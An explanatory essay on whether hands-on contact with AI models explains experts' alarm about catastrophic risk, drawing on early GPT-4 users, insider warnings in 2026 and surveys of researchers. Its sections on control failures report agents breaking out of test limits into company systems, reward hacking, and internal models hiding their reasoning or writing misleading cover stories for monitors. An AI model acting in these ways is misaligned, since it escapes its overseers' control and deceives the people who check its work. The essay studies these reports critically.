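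"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" named no result that would have counted against its claim that GPT-4 showed "sparks of AGI", so no measurement can refute that claim. The claim about breadth has held up, since the same model could write code, discuss a diagnosis and pass a law exam, and earlier models did these things much worse or not at all.

But Bubeck went further on the podcast, saying that GPT-4 would be AGI in the full sense if it could also remember and learn from one conversation to the next. METR's results count against this, because memory between conversations wouldn't stop an agent from repeating a failed action several times in one session. Better memory would have helped GPT-4 with long projects, but it also needed to get better at short ones.

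Bubeck also suggested that GPT-4 became intelligent because its training data was so large and varied that intelligence was the only way to make sense of it. He called this a reasonable hypothesis that might take decades to check. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims*, give a reason to be careful with such explanations. Much simpler statistical models, which nobody calls intelligent, form internal representations that correlate with facts about the world, just like the ones in language models that some people take as a sign of humanlike intelligence. This objection doesn't affect the unicorn, which was evidence of what GPT-4 could do regardless of how it worked internally.

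### Did early users see what was coming?

Early users made few forecasts that anyone can check, and hardly any of these included a date or a probability. These forecasts don't show that access made people better forecasters.

Bubeck said AI had already surprised him before GPT-4. As a doctoral student, he had guessed that machines would beat people at Go by the end of the 2010s and master language perhaps 20 years later, but he thought GPT-3 had basically solved language by 2020. In March 2023 he thought it plausible that AI would come to prove theorems that people couldn't. AI systems have since proved some results that mathematicians had not, so he deserves some credit, though calling something "plausible" is a weak prediction. He also expected that models would soon stop adding invented details when summarizing a text they were given, and said this problem could be "fully solved". That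 was too optimistic, since later models still sometimes did it. He said it wasn't clear whether AI would keep accelerating, which was the most important question.

Labenz told OpenAI that GPT-4 would probably take market share from professionals "extremely quickly". It became popular quickly, but it doesn't seem to have displaced many doctors or lawyers. He also warned that the next generation might be too dangerous to release if there was no progress in safety. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 after almost three more years of work on safeguards, so that condition was never met. The break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 fits his general worry that capabilities would advance faster than the means of controlling them, but many other outcomes would fit it too, because he didn't specify a date or a particular harm.

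In November 2023 Labenz also listed three possible sources of the next breakthrough: further scaling combined with much longer inputs, letting models use more computation while answering, and a replacement for the current architecture. The second became very important within a year, starting with o1. Labenz didn't say which he thought most likely, and he drew all three from published research.

People without early access disagreed just as much. In *GPT-4's successes, and GPT-4's failures*, Marcus said the model had made him more convinced that LeCun was right to see this kind of AI as an off-ramp from the road to AGI. Later that year, Mitchell quoted Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, who had both concluded that machines smarter than people were closer than they or others had thought. Neither is known to have tested GPT-4 before its release. METR's table gives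 Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, a horizon of 320 minutes, about 90 times GPT-4's. So far, Hinton and Bengio look more accurate than Marcus about the direction of progress, although he could still be right that this kind of AI won't lead to AGI.

Early users clearly did have a head start. In the autumn of 2022, Labenz's friends in AI safety research had heard rumours about GPT-4 but no credible summary of its abilities, and he could give them one. That advantage lasted until March 2023, when everyone else could try the model.

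### Why the model and the trend need separate scores

Suppose that horizons grow at a steady rate:

later horizon = present horizon × 2^(months passed ÷ doubling time in months)

A forecaster's error about the doubling time compounds, unlike an error about the present horizon. Suppose a forecaster in March 2023 correctly puts GPT-4's horizon at 3.5 minutes but expects horizons to double once a year. Their prediction for late 2025, 32 months later, is about 22 minutes, which is 14 times too low. A second forecaster puts GPT-4's horizon at 35 minutes, ten times too high, but expects it to double every five months. They predict about 49 hours for late 2025, which is about nine times too high. If progress continued at the same pace for another 32 months, the second forecaster would still be off by a factor of about nine, but the first would be off by a factor of about 200.

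Weeks of work with GPT-4 could improve someone's estimate of its ability at the time. Estimating the doubling time required comparing several models from different years, and the older ones were not secret. Kwa and colleagues give GPT-2, from 2019, a horizon of two seconds. Extending a line from GPT-2 through GPT-4 gives a doubling about every seven months and a horizon of a little over an hour by late 2025. The actual horizon was more than four times as long, but this estimate is still closer than either imaginary forecaster's. Nobody could have drawn the line in 2023, because METR hadn't yet invented the measure.

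The two mistakes can also cancel out. Someone who put GPT-4 at 50 minutes and expected a doubling every year would have predicted the 2025 figure almost exactly, despite being badly wrong about both the model and the trend. Early praise of GPT-4 can look right through the same kind of luck. Bubeck said "superhuman at coding" about a model that failed half the time at tasks lasting a few minutes. The phrase sounds far-sighted now because later AI systems can do hours of programming by themselves.

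## Why does close use of strong models alarm some of the people who build them?

The deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton long thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away. In May 2023 he left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and said 5 to 20 years was now more likely.

Using a model helped change Geoffrey Hinton's mind. For years he had told people it would be a long time before AI could explain why a joke was funny. In Wired's *What Really Made Geoffrey Hinton Into an AI Doomer*, Knight (2023) reports that Hinton made up a joke and gave it to PaLM, a Google language model, which explained it clearly. This was a better test than most because Hinton had set the standard years earlier and a newly invented joke could not be in the training data. But he tried only one joke and judged the answer himself.

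Hinton's other reasons for alarm were arguments about how models learn. He told MIT Technology Review that the brain has about 100 trillion connections and the largest language models had at most about a trillion, yet GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. He inferred that such models might have a better way of learning than the brain. He also pointed out that thousands of copies of a model can each learn something different and then share all of it, which people can't do.

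Andrew Ng had drawn the opposite lesson from the amount of text that translation programs needed. The two observations are compatible, because models store more knowledge in each connection, while people learn more from each example. It isn't obvious which kind of efficiency matters more to whether models overtake people, and nobody can find out by chatting with a model.

A smarter machine also isn't necessarily dangerous. To explain the danger, Hinton relied on the argument that a system able to set its own intermediate goals will tend to seek more control, because control helps with almost any goal. PaLM's explanation of a joke is not evidence for or against this argument.

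### Bengio and Hofstadter

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that the leap made by systems like ChatGPT had surprised him. He had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could arrive within a few years or a couple of decades. Any of the senators could have used the same public product, but Bengio knew better than they did what it was supposed to be unable to do. In 2019 he had given a prominent talk on what neural networks still lacked, mainly slow, deliberate reasoning.

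Bengio's view that AI could be dangerous rests almost entirely on argument. In *How Rogue AIs May Arise* (2023), he argues that brains are biological machines, so a machine can in principle match them. A computer that learned as well as a person would then surpass people, because it has more memory and can exchange information much faster. If someone gave such a system goals that left out human well-being, it could become a threat. Someone who has never used a chatbot can assess each step. ChatGPT changed only Bengio's sense of how soon the argument would matter.

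Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had less contact with the technology but reacted more strongly. In June 2022 he wrote in The Economist about nonsense questions that he and a colleague had put to GPT-3. They asked when the Golden Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt for the second time, and the model answered October 2016. A year later he said in a podcast interview that AI might soon eclipse humanity and could become as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches.

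Hofstadter had based much of his life's work on the idea that thought depends on loops, in which a mind's activity feeds back on itself. GPT-4 produces each word by passing signals through its network in one direction only, and he couldn't see how that could produce anything like thinking. (The model does reread its own output before adding the next word, which is a loop of sorts.) Because he had expected such a machine to fail, based on his theory, its success shocked him more than it would have shocked someone without a theory.

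Hofstadter disliked some of what GPT-4 wrote. In The Atlantic in July 2023, he called an essay it had written in his voice, explaining why he wrote his book, a travesty. His fear also predated the model. Melanie Mitchell, his former student, opens a 2019 book by describing a 2014 visit to Google, where he told a roomful of engineers that he was terrified. He mostly feared then that human creativity would turn out to be easy to imitate, which is a different worry from extinction.

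Each man saw AI do something he had expected to be a long way off. That is a good reason to drop the old forecast but a much weaker reason to adopt any particular new one, since a person can learn that 50 years was wrong without learning whether the right number is five or 25.

### The alarm of 2026

Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter were eminent scientists reacting to models that were public or soon would be. The people who raised the alarm in 2026 were mostly employees, and many had used models that nobody outside their companies could try. Some had already signed a staff letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July.

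Jacob Coxon, whose resignation in September set off the public warnings, was 27 and had been at Anthropic for four months, after earlier work at OpenAI. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reproduces posts in which he says he spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. People who do that job see closely how fast models improve as companies spend more on them, but see much less of how the finished models behave when they act on their own.

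In an interview quoted by The Straits Times, Coxon said that incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face had raised his concern, but he described his change of mind as "mostly a gradual emotional thing and eventually it kind of snapped". Over many months, he could have been influenced by accumulating evidence, by frightened colleagues, or by both. He told The Wall Street Journal that his colleagues increasingly spoke of "crunchtime" and "endgame", according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Exec Admits 'We Do Not Yet Have A Plan'*.

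Employees had resigned with similar warnings before. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that this time, important staff who still worked at Anthropic agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), replied to Coxon's posts that he put the chance of extinction at more than 10%. He added that the risk from present models is low. He fears a much smarter system that emerges once AI takes over the work of improving AI, a shift he said was happening faster than Anthropic had expected.

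So Hubinger's estimate is not a report of what it is like to use Claude. His position may help him judge how fast AI is speeding up AI research, since he can watch it happen. But his experience with current models, which he considers fairly safe, can't settle whether a system smarter than any person would kill people.

Samuel Marks, who works at Anthropic on how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, wrote more generally that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." This might be because senior staff hear about incidents in several teams and know what the company plans to train next. But Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of concerns about safety, so some of the most senior people were worried long before the current models existed. Senior staff also tend to do less hands-on work than junior staff, so the pattern, if Marks is right about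 it, may have little to do with using the models. Marks was giving his impression, and measuring the pattern would take a survey.

### How many witnesses are there?

The most alarming claims came in November. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) writes that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. The sources said the models had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

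Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story, but Mills doesn't name them or say how many employees share their view. People who think a model is too dangerous also have more reason to call a reporter than people who think it is fine. The view was not universal, since other staff found the fear laughable.

It is also hard to tell how many of the alarmed employees reached their view independently. Staff at several companies discussed Coxon's posts in office channels, in encrypted chats and at private dinners, and some joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed. In an invented example, a listener puts the chance of serious danger at 10%, and any one employee is 1.5 times as likely to become alarmed if the danger is real as if it is not. If ten employees become alarmed independently, the listener should raise the estimate to more than 85%, but if one becomes alarmed and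 persuades the other nine, the listener should raise it to only about 14%.

The truth must lie between these extremes, since colleagues who talk to each other also exchange real information, but it may not be near the upper one. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* mentions a possible shared cause, which is the behavior of the models themselves. The commentator Andrew Curran said that attitudes among his acquaintances at the laboratories began to shift in June, and attributed this to models that had become more persistent. This is his own impression of how his acquaintances saw the models.

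### Control failures as evidence

Seeing models fail at tasks every day reassures some engineers, but alarmed staff point to failures to control the models. In 2026, AI agents went outside the limits of their tests and broke into several companies' systems without being asked. *Políticos y expertos alertan de riesgos de la IA* (2026), a report in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, says Marks cited such break-ins as examples of how models frequently misbehave in serious ways.

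The argument that these control failures are evidence of danger is that greater ability removes many capability failures but doesn't by itself remove a mismatch between what people want and what the system does. A more capable system can also accomplish more while pursuing the wrong thing. A video-game boat that exploits its scoring goes round in circles, but an agent that can write software and use the internet may exploit its scoring in ways that harm other people.

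This means that control failures can become rarer and still do more harm overall:

expected harm per task = chance of a control failure × average damage when one happens

Suppose one model has a control failure in one task in 1,000, and each failure does 1 unit of damage on average. Its successor has a control failure in only one task in 10,000, but it works alone for longer and has access to more, so each failure does 50 units of damage on average. The expected harm per task has risen fivefold, although anyone who only counted failures would report a tenfold improvement.

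On this argument, control failures also become harder to notice as models become more capable. Mills reports that developers used to catch rule-breaking by reading the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Her sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If that is right, a fall in observed failures could mean that the models behave better or that they hide their failures better.

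These claims need more support than Axios could give them. A model that writes out fewer steps may just need fewer, as a good mathematician does. It would be more worrying if the written steps were a cover story, but researchers need other evidence of how the model reached its answer to identify one, and the article doesn't describe any. The most quoted line in the piece is an unnamed researcher's prediction that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully." This may well be true, but the researcher cannot have observed it in a model that isn't yet smarter than people.

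The argument also has a gap between ability and damage. People decide what to connect a model to, and a capable model with no network connection and no permission to act can't do much by itself. The argument is therefore strongest where systems have got around such limits, which is why the break-ins of 2026 impressed insiders more than bad behaviour in a chat window would have.

Control failures alone are weak evidence of catastrophic risk, since developers would see some reward hacking even if AI were never going to be very dangerous. Stronger evidence would be failures that became more elaborate, more persistent and better hidden with each generation of models, because that pattern would be more surprising if AI were safe. Staff who have worked on several generations are well placed to see such a trend, though they could also mistake a few memorable incidents for one. The public record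 is mixed, because Rabanser and colleagues found that the most capable agents broke the rules of their customer-service tasks much less often than other agents did.

### Can engineers remove the cause?

Sceptics accept most of these facts but think a model that cheats or breaks rules is doing what its training rewarded. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error to earn a higher score, so it rewards cheating whenever cheating scores well. The sceptics would therefore fix the scoring. This is roughly what Ng means by "engineering problems to be solved", and OpenAI likewise traced its models' goblins to one reward signal.

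The sceptics have a good point about motives. Their explanation doesn't require a system to want power or resent its makers, and people who describe the break-ins as rebellion go beyond the evidence. Researchers can also test the explanation by changing the incentive. If the behaviour disappears, as it often has, the explanation gains support. For example, OpenAI's further training removed most of the indiscriminate obedience that alarmed Nathan Labenz in early GPT-4.

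But alarmed staff give much the same explanation. Mills's article also blames reinforcement learning for teaching models to get around safeguards when that raises their scores. The two sides disagree about whether fixes will keep working. Even an improved score only approximates what people want, and a more capable system will find flaws in it that a weaker one would have missed.

Some fixes also hide the problem. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had a second model read a reasoning model's written thoughts during training on programming tasks. They penalised the reasoning model when its thoughts revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, it still cheated at a high rate but stopped writing down that it intended to. This doesn't show that every fix will go the same way. The researchers advised against putting strong pressure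 of this kind on a model's written reasoning.

Marks thinks that current methods can only "nudge AIs towards better behavior". He describes the industry's tentative plan as building an AI that can align its successors better than people can align today's systems. But developers would have to know that the first such system was doing the job honestly, which they can't yet verify.

Hands-on familiarity could help more with judging whether fixes to a model's behavior last than with estimating extinction risk. Someone who fixed an unwanted behavior in one model can check whether the fix still works in the next model and whether a new problem of the same kind has appeared. A published list of which fixes lasted and which failed would be more useful to outsiders than another estimate of extinction risk.

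### The access gap

*We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) contrasts two imaginary people. One is a manager who uses AI for searches and emails and doesn't understand the hype. The other is a data scientist at Anthropic who watches new models improve all day and discusses them with like-minded friends at night. Part of the difference is effort, which the manager could match, but the data scientist also uses models weeks before their release and sees early data from the training of future models months in advance.

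Neither the manager nor the data scientist can check the other's impression. The manager can't try the model that frightened the data scientist, and the data scientist, who can try the manager's model, has little idea how it performs in an ordinary office with disorganised files and colleagues who don't know how to write a prompt. Each may think the other hasn't been paying attention, even if both describe their experience accurately.

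In the past the gap closed when a company released its model to the public, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Mills reports that the companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use and sell only narrower products based on them. That might be safer for the public, although Anthropic told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Keeping models internal would also prevent outsiders from ever repeating the insiders' observations.

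Outsiders can sometimes check a model's work without having the model. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with an unreleased version of Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about a function closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

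Mathematicians could check Anthropic's claim themselves. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported a day later that dozens of people had compiled the code, that it proved the correct statement, and that several independent checking programs had accepted it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that he checked all 175,187 files on his university's computers and found no errors.

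It is therefore reasonable to call the result formally verified, which is very strong evidence that it is true, but people don't yet understand it. Rubinstein's draft explanation for human readers runs to 265 pages and still depends on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, calls the announcement historic in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) but says that the road to rigorous human understanding will be arduous. The institute had not awarded the prize.

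The proof is good evidence for the insiders' claim that their unreleased models are far more capable than the public ones, though it doesn't show how much of the work was Alpöge's. It is not evidence that those models are hard to control. Mathematical work is unusually easy to check. The volunteers tested an exported copy of the proof, so even malicious code in the original files could not have interfered, and they didn't need to trust the model. Nobody has a comparable procedure for checking an agent's claim that it has stayed within its instructions.

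For claims about control, the nearest substitute is to give independent researchers access. METR's researchers had such access in early 2026 and could report their findings publicly. The employees who spoke to Axios could not publish the tests that had alarmed them, so readers could not judge whether their fear was justified.

### When contact misleads

Even people with full access to a system can draw the wrong conclusion from it. In the mid-1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote a program called ELIZA. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist by picking out words the user typed and turning them into a question or a stock reply. If someone mentioned their mother, the program might ask about their family.

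In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum recalls that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months, began typing to it and soon asked him to leave the room. When he suggested recording everyone's conversations with the program, people accused him of spying on their intimate thoughts. He concluded that a short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

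Calling the secretary "delusional" may be unfair, since a person can want privacy while writing a diary without believing that the diary is listening. But she confided in ELIZA even though she knew it was a program. Weizenbaum was immune mainly because he had written the rules and could see which one produced each reply. Developers of modern language models lack that protection because nobody can read the models that way.

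Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, tested the company's chatbot LaMDA for hateful or discriminatory language as part of his job. After months of conversation he came to believe it was sentient, and he said so publicly in June 2022, telling The Washington Post that he knew a person when he talked to one. Google replied that the evidence didn't support him and dismissed him the following month.

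Lemoine's evidence was mostly what LaMDA wrote about itself. In the conversation he published, he told the model he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether this was true. It agreed. When the Post's reporter asked whether it thought of itself as a person, it answered that it was a dialogue agent. Lemoine said she got this answer because she hadn't treated it as a person.

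Lemoine may have been right about why the answers differed, but his explanation undermines his own evidence too. If the model gives whatever answer a question invites, it would have been just as likely to agree with him whether or not it felt anything. His months of contact gave him many more conversations with the same flaw.

These cases are about minds, but someone can think an AI system is dangerous without thinking it has feelings. The cases count most against alarm that comes from conversation, such as a sense that something in the model is thinking or plotting. They count less against alarm based on Hinton's joke, because explaining a joke correctly is an ability whatever lies behind it. They hardly count against alarm about a computer break-in, because people who have never spoken to the model can examine records of the break-in. An employee's fear may draw on all three, and the employee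 may not know how much each contributes.

### Is the alarm marketing?

Ng and other critics offer a simpler explanation, that the alarm helps sell AI. VandeHei and Allen note that when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to go faster, people see hypocrisy or "fear-based marketing". The timing lends some support to this explanation, since in September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that some reports suggested could reach $2 trillion.

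"This is not a marketing stunt," Coxon wrote, anticipating the charge. He claimed that executives and senior researchers understated their fear to the press and admitted it in private. He also gave up his stake in the company just before the share sale, according to *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026). Messages that Anthropic staff exchanged afterwards support his claim about private fear. One of them wrote, "It's what we've all been saying. It's just public-facing now."

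The staff's statements also make poor advertising, though an investor might take from them only that the technology is powerful. Coxon accused both of his former employers of acting irresponsibly and urged other researchers to consider whether to carry on. Hubinger said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligent system and was not clearly on track to have one. On the day the Axios report appeared, Anthropic's shares fell below their initial price for the first time, in premarket trading. IBTimes UK mentions the fall but does not establish that the report caused it.

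The charge is more plausible against companies than against people who leave them. A chief executive who warns of danger and asks for regulation may be sincere and still have the commercial motives that Ng describes. Employees who stay are somewhere in between. They usually own shares, so they lose money if their warnings drive investors away, but may gain if the warnings make the company look powerful and responsible.

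A resignation is good evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can be wrong. Lemoine also lost his job over what he believed.

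## Do the people who know AI best worry more or less?

Individual stories show that some people who work closely with AI are alarmed about catastrophic risk and others dismiss it, but only surveys can show which view is more common. In surveys, many AI researchers say catastrophe is a real possibility. It is much less clear that working with AI gave them this view, because surveys rarely record what kind of contact respondents have had with it.

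### What researchers say about extinction

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has run them since 2016. The group collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 people.

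The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The wording of the question affects the answers. One version asks only about catastrophes that happen because people cannot control advanced AI. In 2023 its median was 10%, against 5% for the general question, although losing control is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but naming a specific danger seems to make it look more likely. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions an experiment by other researchers with a much larger effect. People gave extinction probabilities almost a million times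 lower when they were shown examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked to answer in the form "1 in X".

AI Impacts doubts that its respondents wrote 5% to mean a tiny chance, since 0% or 1% would have been the natural answer. That is a fair point, but the figures are still better evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously than of how large the danger is.

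The 10% response rate is also a problem. If everyone who ignored the invitation would put the risk below 10%, only about 5% of those invited would put it at 10% or more, compared with 51% of those who answered. AI Impacts has some good reasons to think the truth is far from that extreme. Its 2023 invitation said only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress", participants were paid, and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Researchers put off by questions about extinction would presumably have dropped out when they saw them.

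The answers from December 2024 are too old to reflect the break-ins and resignations of 2026. The news site Cybernews surveyed only 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes them only as people who had contributed to papers on AI. It reports that 39.2% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems and another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 9 points on the first figure, and nothing suggests this sample was random. The survey also came weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation, when the subject was constantly in the news.

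### Thinking about AI and working on it

AI Impacts asked its 2023 respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of machines smarter than people. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" gave a median extinction risk of 5%, the same as the whole group. Those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures. This is good evidence that the median doesn't depend on a minority who specialize in AI risk. It also suggests that thinking about it changes people's estimates less than one might expect, although some people may have thought about it because they were already worried.

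AI Impacts also compared industry with academia, and the median was at least 5% in both, so researchers in industry don't generally find the idea absurd. But an industry researcher who publishes at conferences may do very different work from an engineer who keeps a product running. Staff at the leading AI companies are also probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to survey.

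Another question in the 2023 survey came closer to asking about experience. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked respondents to name the area of AI they had worked in longest and estimate how far it had come towards human-level performance since they started. Extrapolating from each respondent's estimated rate of progress gave a median of 19 more years to reach that level. Sixty percent said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, and 17% said the first half.

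Most of these researchers drew a different lesson from their work than Andrew Ng did from his, perhaps because they were asked to recall years of change instead of considering the systems they currently work with. But their answers are about capability, and someone can expect human-level AI in 19 years without expecting it to be dangerous.

A survey from University College London appears to show much less concern. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 4,260 researchers who had published AI papers, 77% of them at universities or research organisations, surveyed in June and July 2024. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3.4% named existential risk. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs.

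This result is compatible with AI Impacts' numbers. A researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction can still worry most about deepfakes, which already exist. No single worry was very common, and the ranking depends on how finely the researchers divided the answers. They counted "alignment and control", "advanced AI", "safety" and "disempowerment" separately from existential risk. Together the five categories come to at most 12%, since one answer could belong to several of them. That maximum would put them level with malicious use or slightly ahead of it, though some of these answers may have had nothing to do with catastrophe.

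The London survey contains slight evidence that people who do commercial work are less concerned. Respondents in firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%). Engineers who see AI fail every day might answer this way, but so might people who want their industry to have a good reputation.

O'Donovan and his co-authors think their results support an older idea in the sociology of technology, that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than those one step removed. The evidence is weak, because they found that researchers worry about many different things, and people can disagree widely while each is quite sure. To test the idea, a survey would have to measure each person's confidence and compare people at different distances from the work.

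Low participation also weakens the sample. The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which is the share of invited people who started the survey, but the 4,260 responses it analysed are only 4.3% of the 99,516 people it invited. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats researchers as if their work gave them special knowledge of the future, and that asking for a probability hides how unsure the researchers are.

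### Knowing the arguments

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out what separates worried experts from unworried ones. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) He surveyed 111 people with a graduate-level education in machine learning or at least a year of professional experience. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety.

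Field found two clusters of opinion. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, and that people generally overstate catastrophic risks. Those in the other cluster saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected it to develop a drive for self-preservation.

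Most respondents (78% in the paper's abstract, 77% in its table) nevertheless agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". This is a weak claim. Since 43% also said that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. A person can consistently think that researchers should consider a danger and that newspapers exaggerate it.

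Field's findings on how well respondents knew concepts from AI safety drew the most attention. The least concerned respondents knew the fewest of the concepts in the survey. Only 21% of all respondents knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. It is the idea behind Hinton's argument that AI systems will tend to seek control whatever their goals. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than people, 15% thought we could always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

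Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. That may be true, but the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was a modest −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% (0.23²) of the variation in the other. Worry could also lead to knowledge, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship in that field, which Field himself attended.

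In a small experiment within the survey, Field randomly gave each person one of four short passages to read, including one by Stuart Russell on the danger of misaligned AI and a news article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions hardly changed, and the differences between passages were too small to be reliable. If learning the arguments made people worried, Russell's passage should have had some effect. But a few minutes of reading is a poor substitute for months of study, and the sample was too small to detect a slight change.

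Field measured familiarity with arguments rather than with failing systems. An engineer who has spent ten years fixing broken models might never have heard the phrase "instrumental convergence", which a philosophy student could explain without having trained a model. Field's questions on ordinary machine learning didn't measure hands-on experience either, because they covered textbook subjects such as logistic regression, which the more concerned respondents knew slightly less about.

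His comparison by occupation is more relevant. The table gives the average agreement with four statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
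| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People in industry were slightly more inclined than academics to call the risks overstated, but slightly less inclined to say that AGI is too far away or that we can always turn AI off. So as a group, they don't seem to share Ng's reasons. It would be unwise to read much more into the averages, which come from only seven safety researchers and 14 people in industry. If one industry respondent moved from "agree" to "disagree", that group's average would shift by 0.14.

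### Experts and everyone else

AI experts are much more hopeful than the public. In a 2025 Pew Research Center report, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults, as Portfolio notes. Pew surveyed 1,013 experts.

Many AI experts see serious risks in the technology, even when they are optimistic about it overall. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. O'Donovan and his colleagues cite another survey, of 2,352 AI scientists, in which 40.9% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. People who know more about AI seem to expect both greater benefits and greater risks from it.

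The public may be more worried about extinction than the experts. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog post, cites an October 2025 YouGov poll in which 53% of 1,770 American adults said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. A researcher who puts the chance at 10%, the median in AI Impacts' latest survey, would probably call it unlikely. The comparison is rough, since "somewhat likely" has no fixed meaning and the question researchers answered also covered a permanent loss of human power.

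Specialists may also be calmer about some dangers in their own field than other experts are. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gathered the views of 272 experts on 24 risks. Each expert rated the severity of the risks they specialised in, and everyone then chose the three that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked 8th among everyone's concerns but 20th on severity. One explanation in the paper is that risks outside people's expertise may have stood out more to them. Another is that the experts could have had things in mind that the severity scale didn't capture. Weapons and cyberattacks, by contrast, ranked near the top of both lists.

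### Trusting AI and fearing it

People who use AI more don't necessarily trust it more. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of software developers, more respondents used or planned to use AI tools than the year before, but fewer trusted the tools' accuracy. In Wiley's surveys of researchers, AI use and worry about invented facts both rose between 2024 and 2025.

Some of the drop in trust probably came from people using AI and seeing its mistakes, but new users also change the average. Suppose that at first 50 developers in a company use an AI tool and 80% of them trust it. Then the company requires the other 50 to use it, and only 20% of those trust it. Trust among users falls from 80% to 50%, although nobody has changed their mind. To rule this out, researchers have to survey the same people twice.

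Even a real loss of trust in AI tools is weak evidence of how people judge catastrophic risk. When a developer says she doesn't trust an AI tool, she usually means that its next answer may well be wrong. Fear of catastrophe is a belief about what much more capable systems might do, including systems whose answers are nearly always right. A developer can therefore think future models could kill people whether or not she trusts the tools she uses today. In the YouGov poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, and that group likely includes many of the Americans who think AI will probably destroy humanity.

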